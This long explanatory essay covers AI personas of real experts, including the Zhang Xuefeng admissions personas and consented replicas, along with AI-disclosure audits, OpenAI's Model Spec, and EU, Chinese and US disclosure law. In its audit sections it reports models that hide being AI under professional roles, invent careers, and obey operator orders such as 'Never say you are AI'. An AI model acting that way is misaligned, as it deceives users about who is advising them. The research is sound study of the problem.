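Even if Angwin won on every claim, some people would have no remedy. The New York provision protects "any living person", so it wouldn't help the heirs of Sagan or hooks. Users who took bad advice aren't part of the proposed class either. Law360's *Angwin v. Superhuman Platform, Inc* (2026) names John G. Koeltl as the judge and lists no coverage after the day of filing, so for now the claims are best treated as untested.

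### Consulting Zhang Xuefeng after his death

Expert Review gave users advice under the names of experts they hadn't asked for, whereas the AI personas of Zhang Xuefeng, the Chinese admissions adviser, attract people who want his advice in particular. In 2024, families paid 11,999 or 17,999 yuan for admissions packages associated with his service, while some of the personas are free.

In September 2026, Shi and DiFranzo ran six searches on Xiaohongshu and recorded the first 100 results of each. This gave them 472 different posts, 115 of them directly about the personas. They also analysed 917 comments and replies. They grouped this material by theme and did not count opinions, which was sensible because seven discussions supplied 591 of the 773 top-level comments they collected. For videos they used only titles and captions. The researcher who interpreted the posts had helped relatives set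 up a Zhang persona and had found its recommendations hard to judge. The study is good evidence of what people offered, tried and argued about, but it can't show how many families rely on the personas or whether students end up on better courses.

The most detailed account of use comes from the older sibling of a student whose family knew little about admissions. The sibling bought the current year's admissions plans and three years of past records, nearly 600 scanned pages in all. Codex, OpenAI's coding agent, extracted tuition fees, past admission scores and other details, then drew up lists of possible courses. One list prioritized jobs and value for money, and another factored in the student's interests and possible further study.

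Zhang's persona gave the family a way to think about the choice. It weighed tuition against the consequences of choosing badly, considered the prospects of ordinary graduates, and worked backwards from likely jobs. The family then compared these priorities with the student's strengths and interests. They found fields they had not considered, such as supply-chain management, and the student made the final choice.

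This is about the best possible use of a persona, because an archive of Zhang's talks can supply general principles, and the current facts came from elsewhere. But the sibling had to buy the records, operate the software and check the extracted data for errors. A reader asked how anyone could guarantee the figures, and the sibling suggested checking them against the original document. Another reader offered a small payment for help. Nobody compared the results with what Codex would produce from the same records without the persona, so it isn't clear how much Zhang's name, or even his principles, added.

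The seller who advertised consultations with Zhang at home took on much less responsibility. The advertisement appealed to parents who didn't understand admissions and were unhappy with expensive agencies. It left the decisions to parents and students, and ended with the words "I only provide installation services". That last line may describe the service honestly, but the rest of the advertisement sold consultations with Zhang. A parent who paid would have a working program and nobody to ask whether its recommendations were sensible.

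### Whose judgment an update adds

Even if Zhang had lived, his advice would soon have gone out of date once he stopped working. One commenter pointed out that he would have lost his value to the public if he had just repeated last year's advice. Another expected the persona to be obsolete in "one or two years". Others thought his expertise had depended on contacts and sources of information that would not appear in his public talks.

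Shi and DiFranzo's main finding is that updating a persona puts other people's judgment under the expert's name. Some updates are harmless, such as replacing last year's admission scores with this year's, but others require a decision that only Zhang could have made. Suppose he had recommended accounting because it led to steady jobs, and firms then began hiring far fewer accountants. The developer can only guess whether he would have dropped the recommendation or told students to wait for hiring to recover.

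The advice can also reflect the user's own judgment. A commenter who had tried a persona said that it expressed what the user already wanted to do, in Zhang's style. If that is common, a student determined to pursue journalism could consult the persona and believe that a famously blunt adviser agreed with her. Researchers could test this by having users with opposite preferences ask the same question.

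Once an expert's persona is available, people can also use it for tasks the expert never did. Four posts relayed warnings about videos in which an AI version of Zhang predicted the essay topics of the national entrance examination. His reputation for comparing universities is not evidence that software using his face can predict an unpublished question.

### Free help for families who can't pay

Several commenters defended the personas. One reasoned that a free tool that helped more people fit what Zhang had stood for. Another said that opposing his digital return meant opposing families with fewer resources. A third asked how the persona differed from studying his books and then advising others.

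The argument about access deserves weight. A family that can't spend 11,999 yuan on Zhang's firm is choosing between the persona and whatever relatives and teachers can suggest, so advice that is worse than a professional's may still be better than none. The sibling's account is some evidence of this, although it doesn't report how the application turned out.

The argument supports giving free advice, but it is less clear that the advice needs Zhang's name. A developer could release the same principles as an admissions assistant and say which of his books they came from, much as Brewer's imaginary business could mention Strunk and White. Zhang's name would attract more families and persuade them to trust the answers, which is a benefit only if the answers are good. Critics on Xiaohongshu also noted that people who release a persona for free may still gain attention and followers.

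Families with little money are also the least able to do what the sibling did. A patient family can check a score, but it needs some of the knowledge it was looking for to notice that the software has left out a suitable course or given job prospects too much weight. To address this, one free guide recommended that families first use the persona to work out their questions. The persona would ask about budget, location, unacceptable risks and plans for further study, then list what the family needed to verify with official sources. Parents can catch mistakes more easily at that stage because they know their own budget.

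### A replica made with the expert's agreement

John Kaag, a philosopher at the University of Massachusetts Lowell, agreed to provide commentary for a chatbot made by a company called Rebind. He spent 30 hours recording his thoughts and answers to questions about *Walden*, Henry David Thoreau's memoir. He told Times Higher Education that Rebind commissions such commentary under contract and that its software uses the expert's own words in conversations with readers of the book. Kaag dismissed Grammarly's "inspired by" defence as "garbage". He has a stake in the rival approach, but the two products do differ.

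| | Expert Review | Zhang personas | Kaag's chatbot |
|---|---|---|---|
| Did the expert agree? | No | No; others made them after his death | Yes, under contract |
| Source of the advice or commentary | New text from a model, "inspired" by published work | New text from a model, drawing on his books and talks | Kaag's recorded commentary, quoted verbatim |
| Who can correct an answer | Superhuman | Whoever maintains the persona | Rebind, and Kaag if the company asks him |
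| Where a user can complain | Superhuman | The developer or seller, if they reply | Rebind |

Kaag's consent allows Rebind to use his name and recordings for this purpose. Shi and DiFranzo point out that permission needs limits, because agreeing to a reconstruction, to a particular task and to indefinite service are different things. Kaag's chatbot is limited to discussing one book. If Rebind wanted it to advise people on whether to quit their jobs, the company should have to ask Kaag again.

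Consent alone doesn't determine who reviews the answers, corrects mistakes or handles complaints. Quoting an expert verbatim makes errors less likely, since Kaag did say every sentence attributed to him, but software still chooses which sentence to play. This matters little for *Walden*, but suppose Dr. Varga recorded 30 hours about heart disease under a similar contract. She would probably recommend aspirin for many people who have had a heart attack and warn many healthy older people against it. If the software played the first passage to a healthy 70-year-old woman, she would hear the wrong advice for her in Dr. Varga's own words and voice.

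A living expert who has consented can at least do something about this. Dr. Varga's reputation would be at stake, so she would have a reason to test the system before launch, read a sample of conversations each month and insist on changes. Her contract could give her the right to do all three, and to withdraw if the company ignored her. Without those rights, she would take the blame for errors she had no power to fix.

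### Role provenance and its cost

Shi and DiFranzo propose that whoever operates an expert persona should take on one obligation to its users and another to the person whose name it carries. They call this "role provenance". It would show where content came from, as ordinary provenance records do, but also who is now doing the expert's job and what help that person has promised.

A service offering an admissions persona would first tell the family whether it provided installation, help with preparing questions, or a review of the advice by someone qualified. If it provided a review, it would label each recommendation with the admissions year, the name of the responsible reviewer and any unresolved problems. A family with doubts could send its question and the relevant records to that reviewer, who would correct the recommendation or explain what was missing. A change to the model or source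 records would require a new review. Zhang's legitimate representatives could ask the operator to restrict what the persona does or shut it down through a separate channel.

This scheme would stop the seller from advertising a consultation with Zhang and supplying only an installation. It would also give families a living person to question. But a named reviewer is useful only if that person is competent and has time to read the recommendations. An operator could pay someone to approve thousands of them unread, and families would then be trusting a second name without good reason.

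Proper review is expensive, particularly for a service that everyone needs at once. Suppose 10,000 families use a free persona during a two-week application period, and each needs half an hour of a reviewer's time. That is 5,000 hours of work, or 63 people working full time for the two weeks. At 100 yuan an hour, review would cost 500,000 yuan, or 50 yuan per family. A family might gladly pay 50 yuan instead of 11,999, but a developer who gives the persona away has no income to cover it. Changing the model halfway through could double the cost.

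Shi and DiFranzo acknowledge that free personas may have no one willing to review them, and suggest that these personas could just prepare questions. They also say that researchers still need to test whether such arrangements are affordable and whether help reaches the people who ask for it. A rule requiring full review might force the free services to close first and leave the paid ones, which would hurt the families the personas' defenders want to help. Operators could instead keep the principles, credit Zhang's books and take his name off the adviser. That would answer most of the objections to speaking for him, but families unable to judge the recommendations would still need someone to ask.

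## How assistants handle persona requests, and how they should

A patient can get advice in Dr. Varga's name by asking an ordinary AI assistant to answer as her, and a company can write the same instruction into its own app. Both are persona requests, in which a user or operator asks an assistant to speak as someone else. Researchers have tested whether assistants in such roles still acknowledge that they are AI.

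### What models admit when they play a professional

*AI Identity Disclosure Under Professional Personas*, an audit by Alex Diep of Google, tested sixteen open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. Diep gave each model six instructions. Four cast it as a neurosurgeon, a financial adviser, a small business owner or a classical musician. Of the two neutral instructions, one was blank and the other described the model as an AI assistant. Diep then asked how the model had acquired its knowledge, how it reasoned, what its limits were and how it could justify trusting its own judgment. Fifty conversations for each model and instruction produced 19,200 answers, and another AI model judged whether each answer acknowledged being an AI.

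Under the neutral instructions, assistants acknowledged being an AI in more than 99% of answers. Under the professional roles, the average fell to 36.2%. The rate was 60.1% for the financial adviser, 34.3% for the business owner, 26.5% for the musician and 24.0% for the neurosurgeon. On the first question alone, about the source of the assistant's knowledge, the neurosurgeon rate was only 3.8%.

Some answers included an invented career. In one conversation, the assistant playing a neurosurgeon described medical school, a six-year residency and thousands of operations over 25 years. It also admitted uncertainty and limits, so checking for overconfidence would not have shown a patient that the surgeon was invented.

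The gap between the professions may come from the instructions rather than the jobs. Diep described the neurosurgeon as renowned, with experience at top medical centers, and the financial adviser as having helped hundreds of clients. Diep also did not ask the models outright whether they were AI, so a model that didn't mention it was not necessarily denying it. But the judge counted any acknowledgment of being AI, even if the model went on talking like a surgeon. Diep checked 177 of the judge's decisions by hand and agreed with 168.

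Average rates of disclosing being an AI across the professional roles ranged from 2.8% to 74.2% depending on the model, and larger models did not reliably disclose more often. Some models' rates were 55 to 69 percentage points higher as a financial adviser than as a neurosurgeon. An operator therefore can't infer how a model will behave in one role from how it behaves in another, or with no role at all.

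In a separate experiment with 12,800 answers, Diep kept the neurosurgeon role and changed its wording.

| Change to the neurosurgeon instruction | Answers that acknowledged being an AI |
|---|---|
| None | 22.7% |
| "You are roleplaying as" instead of "You are" | 12.4% |
| Added "Always prioritize honesty" | 26.2% |
| Added "If asked about your true nature, answer honestly" | 66.6% |

The last instruction closed a little over half of the gap between the plain neurosurgeon and the neutral conditions, while still letting the model play the surgeon. It raised the rate by more than 10 points in twelve of the sixteen models, but individual results ranged from a fall of 8 points to a rise of 89.5. The general appeal to honesty did little, perhaps because a model can apply it to medical answers but not to what it says about its own background. Calling the exercise role-play lowered the rate, which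 makes some sense, since people who agree to play a part usually try to stay in it.

### Asking the question directly

*RealityTest* (2026), a benchmark from the UK's AI Security Institute, asked models outright whether they were human, including commercial models from Anthropic, OpenAI and Google. To collect realistic questions, the researchers first showed 784 people in 49 countries the last message of an ambiguous conversation and asked what they would say next to find out whether the other party was human. People asked directly in only 30.9% of the 3,152 replies. Some asked a personal question, such as whether the speaker was married, or tried a test, such as requesting a video call. Many didn't raise the subject at all.

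The researchers then gave 17 text models and 6 speech models roles in situations such as customer service, companionship and financial scams, and asked them the direct questions. The roles contained no instructions about disclosure. Only a plain statement that the speaker was an AI counted as disclosure, so an evasive answer scored no better than a claim to be human.

Claude Haiku 4.5 disclosed that it was an AI 92% of the time, GPT-5.1 86%, Claude Opus 4.6 66% and GPT-4o 13%. The lowest rate for a text model was 8%, and Google's models were among the least likely to disclose. Speech models ranged from 10% to 57%. The phrasing of the question accounted for more of the variation than the choice of model, even though every question in this part of the test was direct. A developer who tests a persona only by asking "Are you an AI?" could therefore get a misleadingly good result.

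Operators can also suppress disclosure. The researchers tested the three best text models and the three best speech models with different instructions. The six models disclosed that they were AI in 75% to 91% of cases with no role, and in 52% to 78% with a role. When told "Never say you are AI", they did so in 3% to 27%. Claude Opus 4.6 fell from nearly 90% with no role to less than 5% with that instruction.

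These figures suggest that a persona should identify itself as an AI before anyone asks. If 31% of suspicious patients ask directly and the persona answers plainly 66% of the time, only about 20% of them will find out by asking directly. With the suppressing sentence, fewer than 2% will. Others might find out through indirect questions, but they would have to get the software to reveal it by mistake. OpenAI has since released several models, including GPT-6.2 in November 2026, according to Releasebot's *OpenAI Models Updates & Release Notes* (2026), so the rates for current models may differ.

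Neither audit asked a model to speak as a real, named expert, which is a harder problem to deal with. The neurosurgeon with thousands of operations was invented, so a patient who searched for that surgeon would find no one. But a persona of Dr. Varga could describe her real training and career, and a patient could confirm every detail and still have no good reason to believe the advice.

The persona could also pass both audits by replying "I'm an AI version of Dr. Varga." As with an AI label, the patient would still not know whether Dr. Varga had approved the advice. Neither audit tested whether a model would answer truthfully if asked about her approval.

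### OpenAI's rules on honesty and role-play

OpenAI describes how it wants its models to behave in its public Model Spec. The October 2025 version (OpenAI, 2025) made some rules fixed and others defaults that a developer or user could override. The rule against lying was a default that only an explicit instruction could override. It barred models from misleading users, developers or third parties, either by making false statements or by leaving out something important.

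In one of OpenAI's examples, a developer names its product Fred and doesn't want users to know that it runs on GPT-4. When a user asks, OpenAI marks as correct a reply in which Fred says it isn't sure and is just a bot. OpenAI acknowledges that the developer is instructing the assistant to lie. It adds that using a model's output to mislead people may break its usage policies, which leaves enforcement to the company rather than the model. Fred admits to being a bot, so the example doesn't show whether a developer could have a model claim to be human.

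It is also unclear what these rules imply for an operator who writes only "You are Dr. Ruth Varga". One reading is that the operator has explicitly ordered the model to claim her identity. Another is that the operator has merely assigned a part, which would not be enough to permit lies about who is speaking. The second reading seems better, because under the first a role would cancel the honesty rule in exactly the cases where people need it. Most of the models in Diep's audit behaved more like the first. OpenAI's rule made honesty the default and required an explicit instruction to depart from it, whereas those models usually needed an explicit instruction to return to it. (OpenAI supplied few of them, and its rules don't bind other developers.)

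The 2025 document had models go along with role-play and creative work without insisting on an objective point of view. It also allowed them to invent official statistics for a satirical article, since a statement isn't a lie if the user has no reasonable expectation of truth. This reasoning works well when the user is the only audience. But a satirist's readers or a seller's customers may have very different expectations, and the model may have no information about them. OpenAI acknowledged that a model inside a developer's app can't determine whether there is a separate end user, or what that person sees.

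OpenAI trusted developers because it believed that those who impose overly restrictive rules on users would lose out in an open market. An app that refuses too much may well lose customers to competitors, but a persona that misleads people is less likely to, because customers who believe they are getting Dr. Varga's advice have no reason to leave. OpenAI promised more transparency in its own products, such as ChatGPT, and encouraged, but did not require, developers to offer the same.

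OpenAI revised its Model Spec on 29 October 2026. OpenAI's *An updated Model Spec for more capable and beneficial AI* explains that models need good judgment in situations their instructions don't address. The company now groups its guidance under five values: staying faithful to what people intend, limiting harm, being honest and open, helping people decide for themselves, and acting with care. According to Newsroom America's *OpenAI Updates Model Spec Around Five Core Values* (2026), care includes attending to the circumstances of everyone affected and following relevant professional norms. Those norms should weigh against issuing medical advice in the name of a doctor who hasn't seen it, since the profession would not tolerate a human doing so.

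*OpenAI Updates Its Model Spec* (Mowshowitz, 2026) compares the revised version with the earlier one and finds them similar in philosophy and practice. The order of authority is fundamentally the same, and users can still explicitly override rules at the user level. OpenAI did change some defaults, so the 2025 examples illustrate its reasoning but not necessarily every current rule. Mowshowitz complains that many of the new examples have obvious answers and give little help with difficult cases. Imitating an expert is a difficult case because the user's wishes, the expert's interests and the audience's beliefs can conflict.

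Mowshowitz also contrasts OpenAI's reliance on rules of action with Anthropic's constitution for its Claude models, which emphasises character and virtue. Outsiders can more easily check whether a model has followed a rule such as "never claim a named person's endorsement without evidence of consent". A model with sound character might better handle a request that nobody foresaw, such as a eulogy in the dead expert's voice, but outsiders would find it harder to judge whether the model had behaved correctly.

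Models don't always follow the rules. Cornelißen (2026), in *OpenAIs Model Spec regelt jetzt das Erinnern*, quotes OpenAI's admission that its production models "do not yet fully reflect the Model Spec". In tests across the whole document, OpenAI measured compliance of 72% for GPT-4o, 89% for GPT-5 Thinking and 87% for GPT-5.4 Thinking. These overall scores can hide low rates of disclosure. In *RealityTest*, GPT-4o plainly disclosed being an AI in only 13% of cases. A model could also raise its compliance score by deflecting questions as Fred does, since OpenAI counted that as the right answer.

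### Refusing, framing or allowing

An assistant could decline to speak as any living expert. It then wouldn't need to predict where its words will end up. A user may ask for a harmless exercise and later post the result without the surrounding explanation. Even people who see a warning may not fully discount what follows, as the deepfake experiments showed. The user often loses little by a refusal, since the assistant can give the same information in its own voice, and an expert role tends to make a model sound more expert without making it more accurate.

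But a rule against speaking as living experts would also stop a medical student from rehearsing a debate with an imitation of a famous opponent, and a satirist from mocking a doctor who sells useless pills. There is good reason to protect living people, who can still object, but the rule would do nothing for the audience of a persona like Zhang Xuefeng's.

Another policy is to allow the imitation as long as the assistant frames it clearly. It might explain that it is drawing on Dr. Varga's columns up to a certain year, that the rest is a guess, and that she has neither seen nor approved the answer. This serves users who want to explore how an expert thinks, and it has some experimental support. Revealing a campaign chatbot's instructions roughly halved its influence, while a bare AI label had no effect, and Diep's neurosurgeon shows that many models can be more open about themselves without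 giving up the role. But the frame protects only people who see it. A sentence at the start of a chat is lost when someone copies a later paragraph onto a website, and by the twentieth message the user may have stopped thinking about it.

One argument for allowing imitation freely is that people have always learned by it. Students write in the style of writers they admire and argue the side of thinkers they oppose. Another is that a person who types "answer as Dr. Varga" knows she isn't there, so the assistant deceives nobody by complying. If he later publishes the answer as hers, he is the one deceiving people, and the law can pursue him. There is also reason to be wary of letting a few AI companies decide which prominent people the public may imitate, because experts who dislike criticism would be the first to ask for protection. Finally, as the defenders of the Zhang personas argued, a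 free imitation may help people who could never afford the original.

These are good arguments for creative and educational uses, but users know less than the arguments require. A patient may know that software wrote the answer, still think Dr. Varga would have told him the same thing, and take the aspirin. Holding the publisher responsible for any deception also does little to help people who buy pills from an anonymous seller.

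Framing is the best general policy because it keeps most of the value of imitation and addresses the most common misunderstanding. However, it is unnecessary for some requests and insufficient for others. An obvious joke shouldn't need a medical disclaimer, and a disclaimer in the chat doesn't make it safe to write a fake testimonial that will appear elsewhere.

### Six requests about Dr. Varga

The table compares six requests by what the eventual audience will believe, whether Dr. Varga consented, who answers for mistakes and what could go wrong.

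| Request | What the audience will believe | Her consent | Who answers for errors | What is at stake |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Summarise her published view | She holds this view | Not needed for a fair summary | Whoever publishes the summary; she answers for the original | Misreporting her, which readers can check |
| Practise her prose style | The user wrote it, while it stays private | Not needed | The user | Very little, unless it appears as hers |
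| Write a parody | Someone is making fun of her, if the joke is clear | Not given | The parodist | Her dignity, and confusion if a clip spreads |
| Answer a private medical question as her | She would probably give this advice | Not given | The assistant's operator, if anyone | The user's health |
| Draft her product endorsement for publication | She uses and recommends the product | Not given, unless the user works with her | The seller, if buyers can trace him | Buyers' money and health, and her reputation |
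| Run an operator's authorised replica | She stands behind the answers | Given for the system, but not for each answer | The operator, though patients may blame her | Patients' health and her reputation |

All three policies permit the summary, because the assistant can report Dr. Varga's opinion without pretending to be her. It should write "In her column of March 2024, Dr. Varga argued" rather than "I believe", quote the important sentence exactly, and give enough detail for a reader to find the column. The date matters most on subjects where she has changed her mind, such as aspirin. If the user asks what she thinks about a drug she has never discussed, the assistant should say so before offering to explain what other cardiologists have written.

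The assistant should allow an exercise in her prose style just as readily. It can write a passage about taking the stairs in short sentences with a dry joke at the end, then explain how she gets the effect. It should preferably choose a subject that involves no medical doses, since a convincing paragraph with a wrong dose might still circulate after the exercise is over. If the user wants to publish the result as a column headed "From our heart specialist", the assistant should suggest a byline naming the real author.

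Refusing to imitate living experts does the most harm in the case of the parody. Dr. Varga would presumably never agree to a sketch in which she prescribes bacon, and satire would be worthless if it needed the target's permission. A formal notice after every joke would spoil the sketch. The writer can protect the audience better by making the text absurd. If the fictional Dr. Varga prescribes eleven rashers a day, even a ten-second clip will look like a joke. If she recommends a plausible dose of a real drug, the clip could pass for advice, and the assistant should change that line even when the user insists that everyone will get the joke.

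A medical question calls for more caution, even if only the user will read the answer. Suppose a 68-year-old man who has never had heart trouble asks the assistant to answer as Dr. Varga and tell him whether to take a low-dose aspirin every morning. Under a policy of free imitation, he would get whatever the model predicts she would say, in her confident manner. In its 2025 document, OpenAI ranked a confident wrong answer as the worst outcome, below a hedged wrong answer and no answer. Imitating a doctor known for plain speaking may push the model towards a confident wrong answer, because hedges would sound out of character.

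Framing the imitation would be an improvement, but it would still leave him to decide how much of Dr. Varga's authority to subtract from the answer. He can't do that sum. The assistant can spare him the trouble by answering the medical question in its own voice:

> Dr. Varga hasn't seen your question, and I can't speak for her. Doctors generally advise people your age who have never had a heart attack or stroke not to start taking aspirin every day, because the risk of serious bleeding tends to outweigh the benefit. The advice may be different if you have a stent or diseased arteries. If you already take aspirin, it's best to talk to your doctor or pharmacist before you stop, and to tell them about any ulcers or past bleeding and your other medicines, especially blood thinners. If you paste in one of Dr. Varga's columns about aspirin, I'll explain what she wrote and whether the advice has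 changed since.

The reply keeps everything that could help the patient: an answer to his question, the facts that would change that answer, and an honest way to learn what Dr. Varga thinks. It leaves out only the suggestion that she gave the advice. An assistant could strengthen the answer by linking to the evidence. OpenAI's healthcare configurations, which Releasebot lists among the releases of November 2026, can search an index of medical research and return findings with citations. A citation supports the advice better than an imitated voice does, because the patient, or at least his pharmacist, can look it up.

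A medical student who wants to practise taking a history from "Dr. Varga" is in a different position, because he won't act on what she prescribes. The assistant could give a short explanation at the start, play her, and step out of the role if the student began asking about his own chest pain.

In the product endorsement case, suppose a seller asks for three sentences for his website in which Dr. Varga says she takes a certain fish-oil capsule every morning and recommends it to her patients. Framing fails completely here, because even if the assistant explains that Dr. Varga has not approved the words, the seller will copy only the three sentences and shoppers will never see the chat. The 2025 honesty rule covered third parties such as these shoppers, but it protected them only weakly, because it was a default that a user could explicitly override. Shoppers would have to rely on OpenAI's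 fixed rules, which include prohibitions on breaking the law, which a false endorsement might well do.

The assistant shouldn't write Dr. Varga's testimonial, but it can still help sell the capsules. It can describe the product in the company's own voice, using claims the company can support, and draft a letter asking her whether she would try the capsules and comment. If she agrees, she can give shoppers an opinion they have reason to take seriously.

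The hardest case is a user who claims to work for Dr. Varga. Ghostwriting for her would be legitimate if she adopted the draft, but an assistant usually can't check the claim. If 80 of every 100 such requests come from people who will show her the draft and 20 from people who won't, refusing outright lets down 80 honest users to prevent at most 20 false endorsements. Some of those 20 sellers will write their own anyway. Complying helps the dishonest users as well as the honest ones. The assistant could instead write the surrounding text, leave a gap for Dr. Varga's opinion and list a few questions for her, such as whether she uses the product and what she has noticed. This would take honest users a few more minutes and give the others no endorsement to publish in her name.

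Context can change how an assistant should respond to a persona request. Newsroom America reports that the October 2026 revision added guidance on how earlier conversations and memories should inform a model's understanding of what people want. If Dr. Varga has spent an hour with the assistant revising her own article about fish oil and then asks for three sentences about the brand she takes, it would be silly to treat her as an impostor. A single unsupported line such as "I have her permission" deserves less weight, because an impostor can type it just as easily.

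An assistant should agree to act as the authorised replica, since Dr. Varga has consented to it. A hospital might commission one to answer patients' questions about heart procedures, using a script she has approved for common questions and a language model for the rest. A ban on speaking as living experts would deprive patients of something useful unless it exempted such replicas. But a model can't confirm her consent from the hospital's instruction, because anyone could copy it. The company that supplies the model should therefore check the agreement with her before opening the service.

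Dr. Varga's consent to the use of her face and voice doesn't extend to letting a patient mistake the software for her, because she can't agree to that on his behalf. The replica should therefore introduce itself as an AI version of Dr. Varga run by the hospital, and explain that she approved the standard answers but has not seen this conversation. It can speak in the first person when it uses her script. Beyond the script, it should speak as itself and avoid phrases such as "in my experience", because the experience is hers and she hasn't applied it to this patient.

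Diep's results suggest that the hospital should spell all this out in the instructions rather than just ask the model to be honest. It should then test the finished replica, since the same instruction helped some models far more than others. One patient may ask whether he is talking to a machine, while another asks, "Doctor, would you take this yourself?" The truthful reply to the second question is that the replica takes no medicine, followed by whatever Dr. Varga has agreed to disclose about her own.

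If the hospital instead orders the model never to say it is an AI, the model should ignore that instruction and keep helping the patient. *RealityTest* suggests that even the better models of early 2026 would usually have followed it. Until that changes, patients depend largely on the hospital to protect them, and it should give them the phone number of someone who can correct a wrong answer and tell Dr. Varga about it.

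## Disclosure rules and how to test them

A hospital that runs a replica of Dr. Varga in the European Union must tell patients that they are talking to software. The EU's AI Act doesn't require the hospital to add that she has never seen their conversation. The main Chinese and American rules protect her name and voice, but they don't require a company to tell the audience whether she approved the advice. Experiments could show whether such a notice would help.

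### The EU's AI Act

Article 50 of the AI Act, which deals with disclosure, has applied since 2 August 2026. The European Commission's *Guidelines on the implementation of the transparency obligations for certain AI systems* (2026) explain how officials read it, although only the EU's Court of Justice can settle what it means. Three of its duties affect imitated experts:

- A company that offers a chatbot must design it to inform people, by their first exchange at the latest, that they are dealing with AI.
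- A company that offers software for generating text, sound, images or video must add a hidden mark that other software can detect.
- Anyone who uses AI professionally to make a deepfake, or to publish text on a matter of public interest, must disclose that AI made or altered it, in a way people can notice without special tools.

The Commission doesn't consider a line in the terms and conditions, or calling the software an "assistant", enough to disclose that a chatbot is AI. One clear notice will usually do, but services that give health advice will probably need to repeat it. A chatbot must also identify itself as AI whenever someone asks what it is. Many of the models in *RealityTest* often failed to do this when they played human roles.

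The deepfake duty covers cloned voices and digital replicas of real people. It also covers realistic invented people, because the Commission takes the Act's reference to "existing persons" to include anyone who could plausibly exist. An invented cardiologist on YouTube therefore needs a label, just as a copy of Dr. Varga does. Someone who makes a deepfake for purely personal reasons is exempt, even if they post it on social media, but a seller who regularly earns money from deepfakes is not. A platform that only hosts the video has no labelling duty under the Act, though the Commission urges it to keep any label in place.

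One of the Commission's examples of a deepfake is a realistic avatar of a chief executive congratulating staff on the year's results. The example applies whether or not the chief executive approved the speech. By the same reasoning, Dr. Varga's approved replica and a fraudster's copy of her would carry the same label.

AI-written text never counts as a deepfake under the EU AI Act, as Garina (2026) notes in *The EU's AI Transparency Code of Practice, Explained*. If it is published and about public health, it still needs a label unless someone with relevant knowledge has checked its substance and a person or company takes editorial responsibility for it. The Commission wants the responsible party's contact details to be easy to find.

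This exemption requires someone to be accountable for the text, but that person doesn't have to be the expert whose style it copies. A website could ask another cardiologist to check an imitation of Dr. Varga's column and then publish it without a label. The cardiologist would probably remove the aspirin advice, but regular readers would still think Dr. Varga had written the rest.

The Commission comes closest to addressing endorsement in its expectations for AI agents, which carry out tasks such as booking appointments. It expects an agent to disclose that it is AI and whom it is acting for. If Dr. Varga's replica booked a scan, it would have to name the hospital, but it wouldn't have to say that she had not recommended the scan.

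The European Commission's *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content* (2026) gives companies a voluntary way to show that they comply, and offers them a common EU icon. About 190 organisations had signed it by the end of July, according to the Commission's web page on the code. The drafters acknowledge that the label is meant to tell people that content is artificial in origin, not whether it is trustworthy.

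The European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) amended the AI Act in July. It postponed the rules for high-risk systems to 2027 and 2028 but barely changed the disclosure duties. The only concession was to give companies whose generators were on the market before 2 August until 2 December 2026 to add the hidden marks. That deadline has passed, so all three duties now apply in full. A company that breaks them risks a fine of up to €15 million or 3% of its worldwide annual turnover, whichever is higher (for small firms, whichever is lower).

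### China and the United States

China's labelling measures, which took effect in September 2025, divide the duty to disclose among AI providers, platforms and users, as Shi and DiFranzo explain. On 7 September 2026, the Supreme People's Court issued guidance on AI disputes. Newsgd's *China's top court issues guidelines for AI disputes, targeting deepfakes, price discrimination* reports that making a recognisable avatar of someone without consent infringes that person's rights, as does training a model to imitate their recognisable voice without permission.

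The guidance also covers people who have died. Article 994 of China's Civil Code already lets close relatives protect some of a dead person's interests, such as their name and likeness. According to Shi and DiFranzo, the court has now addressed AI uses that infringe those interests and what providers must do when notified. Zhang Xuefeng's relatives may have a clearer way to challenge AI personas based on him. The guidance is less useful to a family choosing a university, who need to know whose judgment they are getting.

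American law focuses on false claims. Under the FTC's endorsement guides, an endorsement must reflect the endorser's honest opinion. If an advertiser presents the endorser as an expert, that person must have used their expertise to assess the product. If Dr. Varga licensed the use of her face but never assessed the capsules, the endorsement would not meet that condition.

A separate FTC rule, in force since April 2024, forbids posing as a business or government body or falsely claiming its endorsement. It would apply to a fake Dr. Varga who claimed to speak for her hospital, but less clearly to one who spoke only for herself. In 2024, the FTC proposed extending the rule to cover impersonation of individuals. Individuals can already sue under state publicity laws, as Julia Angwin has done over Grammarly's Expert Review.

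The National Advertising Division, the advertising industry's own watchdog, has a further objection to testimonials from software. MediaPost's *As Fake AI Influencers Grow, NAD Takes Notice* (2026) quotes one of its vice presidents, who points out that an avatar "by its very nature cannot have used a product". An AI label would not solve this, because a labelled avatar that claimed to sleep better since taking a capsule would still be describing an experience it never had.

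| Rule | Does it require an AI label? | How it deals with endorsement or consent |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, Article 50 | Yes | An AI agent must reveal whom it acts for; other laws govern consent |
| China's labelling measures | Yes | They concern AI origin |
| Chinese court guidance | No | A recognisable replica made without consent infringes the person's rights |
| FTC endorsement guides | No | Endorsements must be honest, and an expert's must rest on real expertise |
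| FTC impersonation rule | No | It forbids false claims of endorsement by a business or government body |
| State publicity laws | No | People can object to commercial use of their identity |

None of these rules requires a non-endorsement notice. The American rules come closest, because they forbid the false impression that such a notice would correct. Fraudsters would ignore a requirement to add one, so the requirement would mostly help customers of identifiable companies.

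The EU could easily add one. The European Commission's March draft, *Bozza Codice di condotta su trasparenza contenuti IA* (2026), favors a label with a second layer that gives more detail when a user opens it. It also expresses the hope that the icons and accompanying text will be tested before release. The Commission will review the code at least every two years, according to its questions and answers on the *Code of Practice on Transparency of AI-Generated Content*. A good experiment could be finished well before the first review.

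### An experiment with three sources and three notices

One proposed experiment would show participants identical written answers to health questions but vary who appears to give them. A third would get the answers from an unnamed assistant, a third from "a cardiologist", and a third from a named expert with a photograph, speaking in the first person. The named experts would be real people who had agreed to take part. The researchers would recruit only participants who already knew and respected at least one of these experts, and would check this before assigning anyone to a group.

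Each of these thirds would divide into three groups by notice. One would see no notice, one would see "AI wrote this answer," and one would see a non-endorsement notice, such as "Dr. Varga did not say, review or approve this answer." For the other two sources, the non-endorsement notice would read "No doctor said, reviewed or approved this answer." Half of the answers would be correct and half wrong. Three sources, three notice conditions and two kinds of answer make 18 combinations.

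The questions must be ones where a mistake is harmless, such as which of two soups contains more salt. Participants would earn a small bonus for each correct choice, so following bad advice would cost them money. Reliance would be the percentage of choices that matched the advice. Some participants would have made the same choice without the advice, but every group would answer the same questions, so this would cancel out when the groups are compared.

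Two subtractions give the main results:

*credibility transfer* = reliance on the named expert − reliance on the unnamed assistant

*notice's effect* = transfer with the notice − transfer without it

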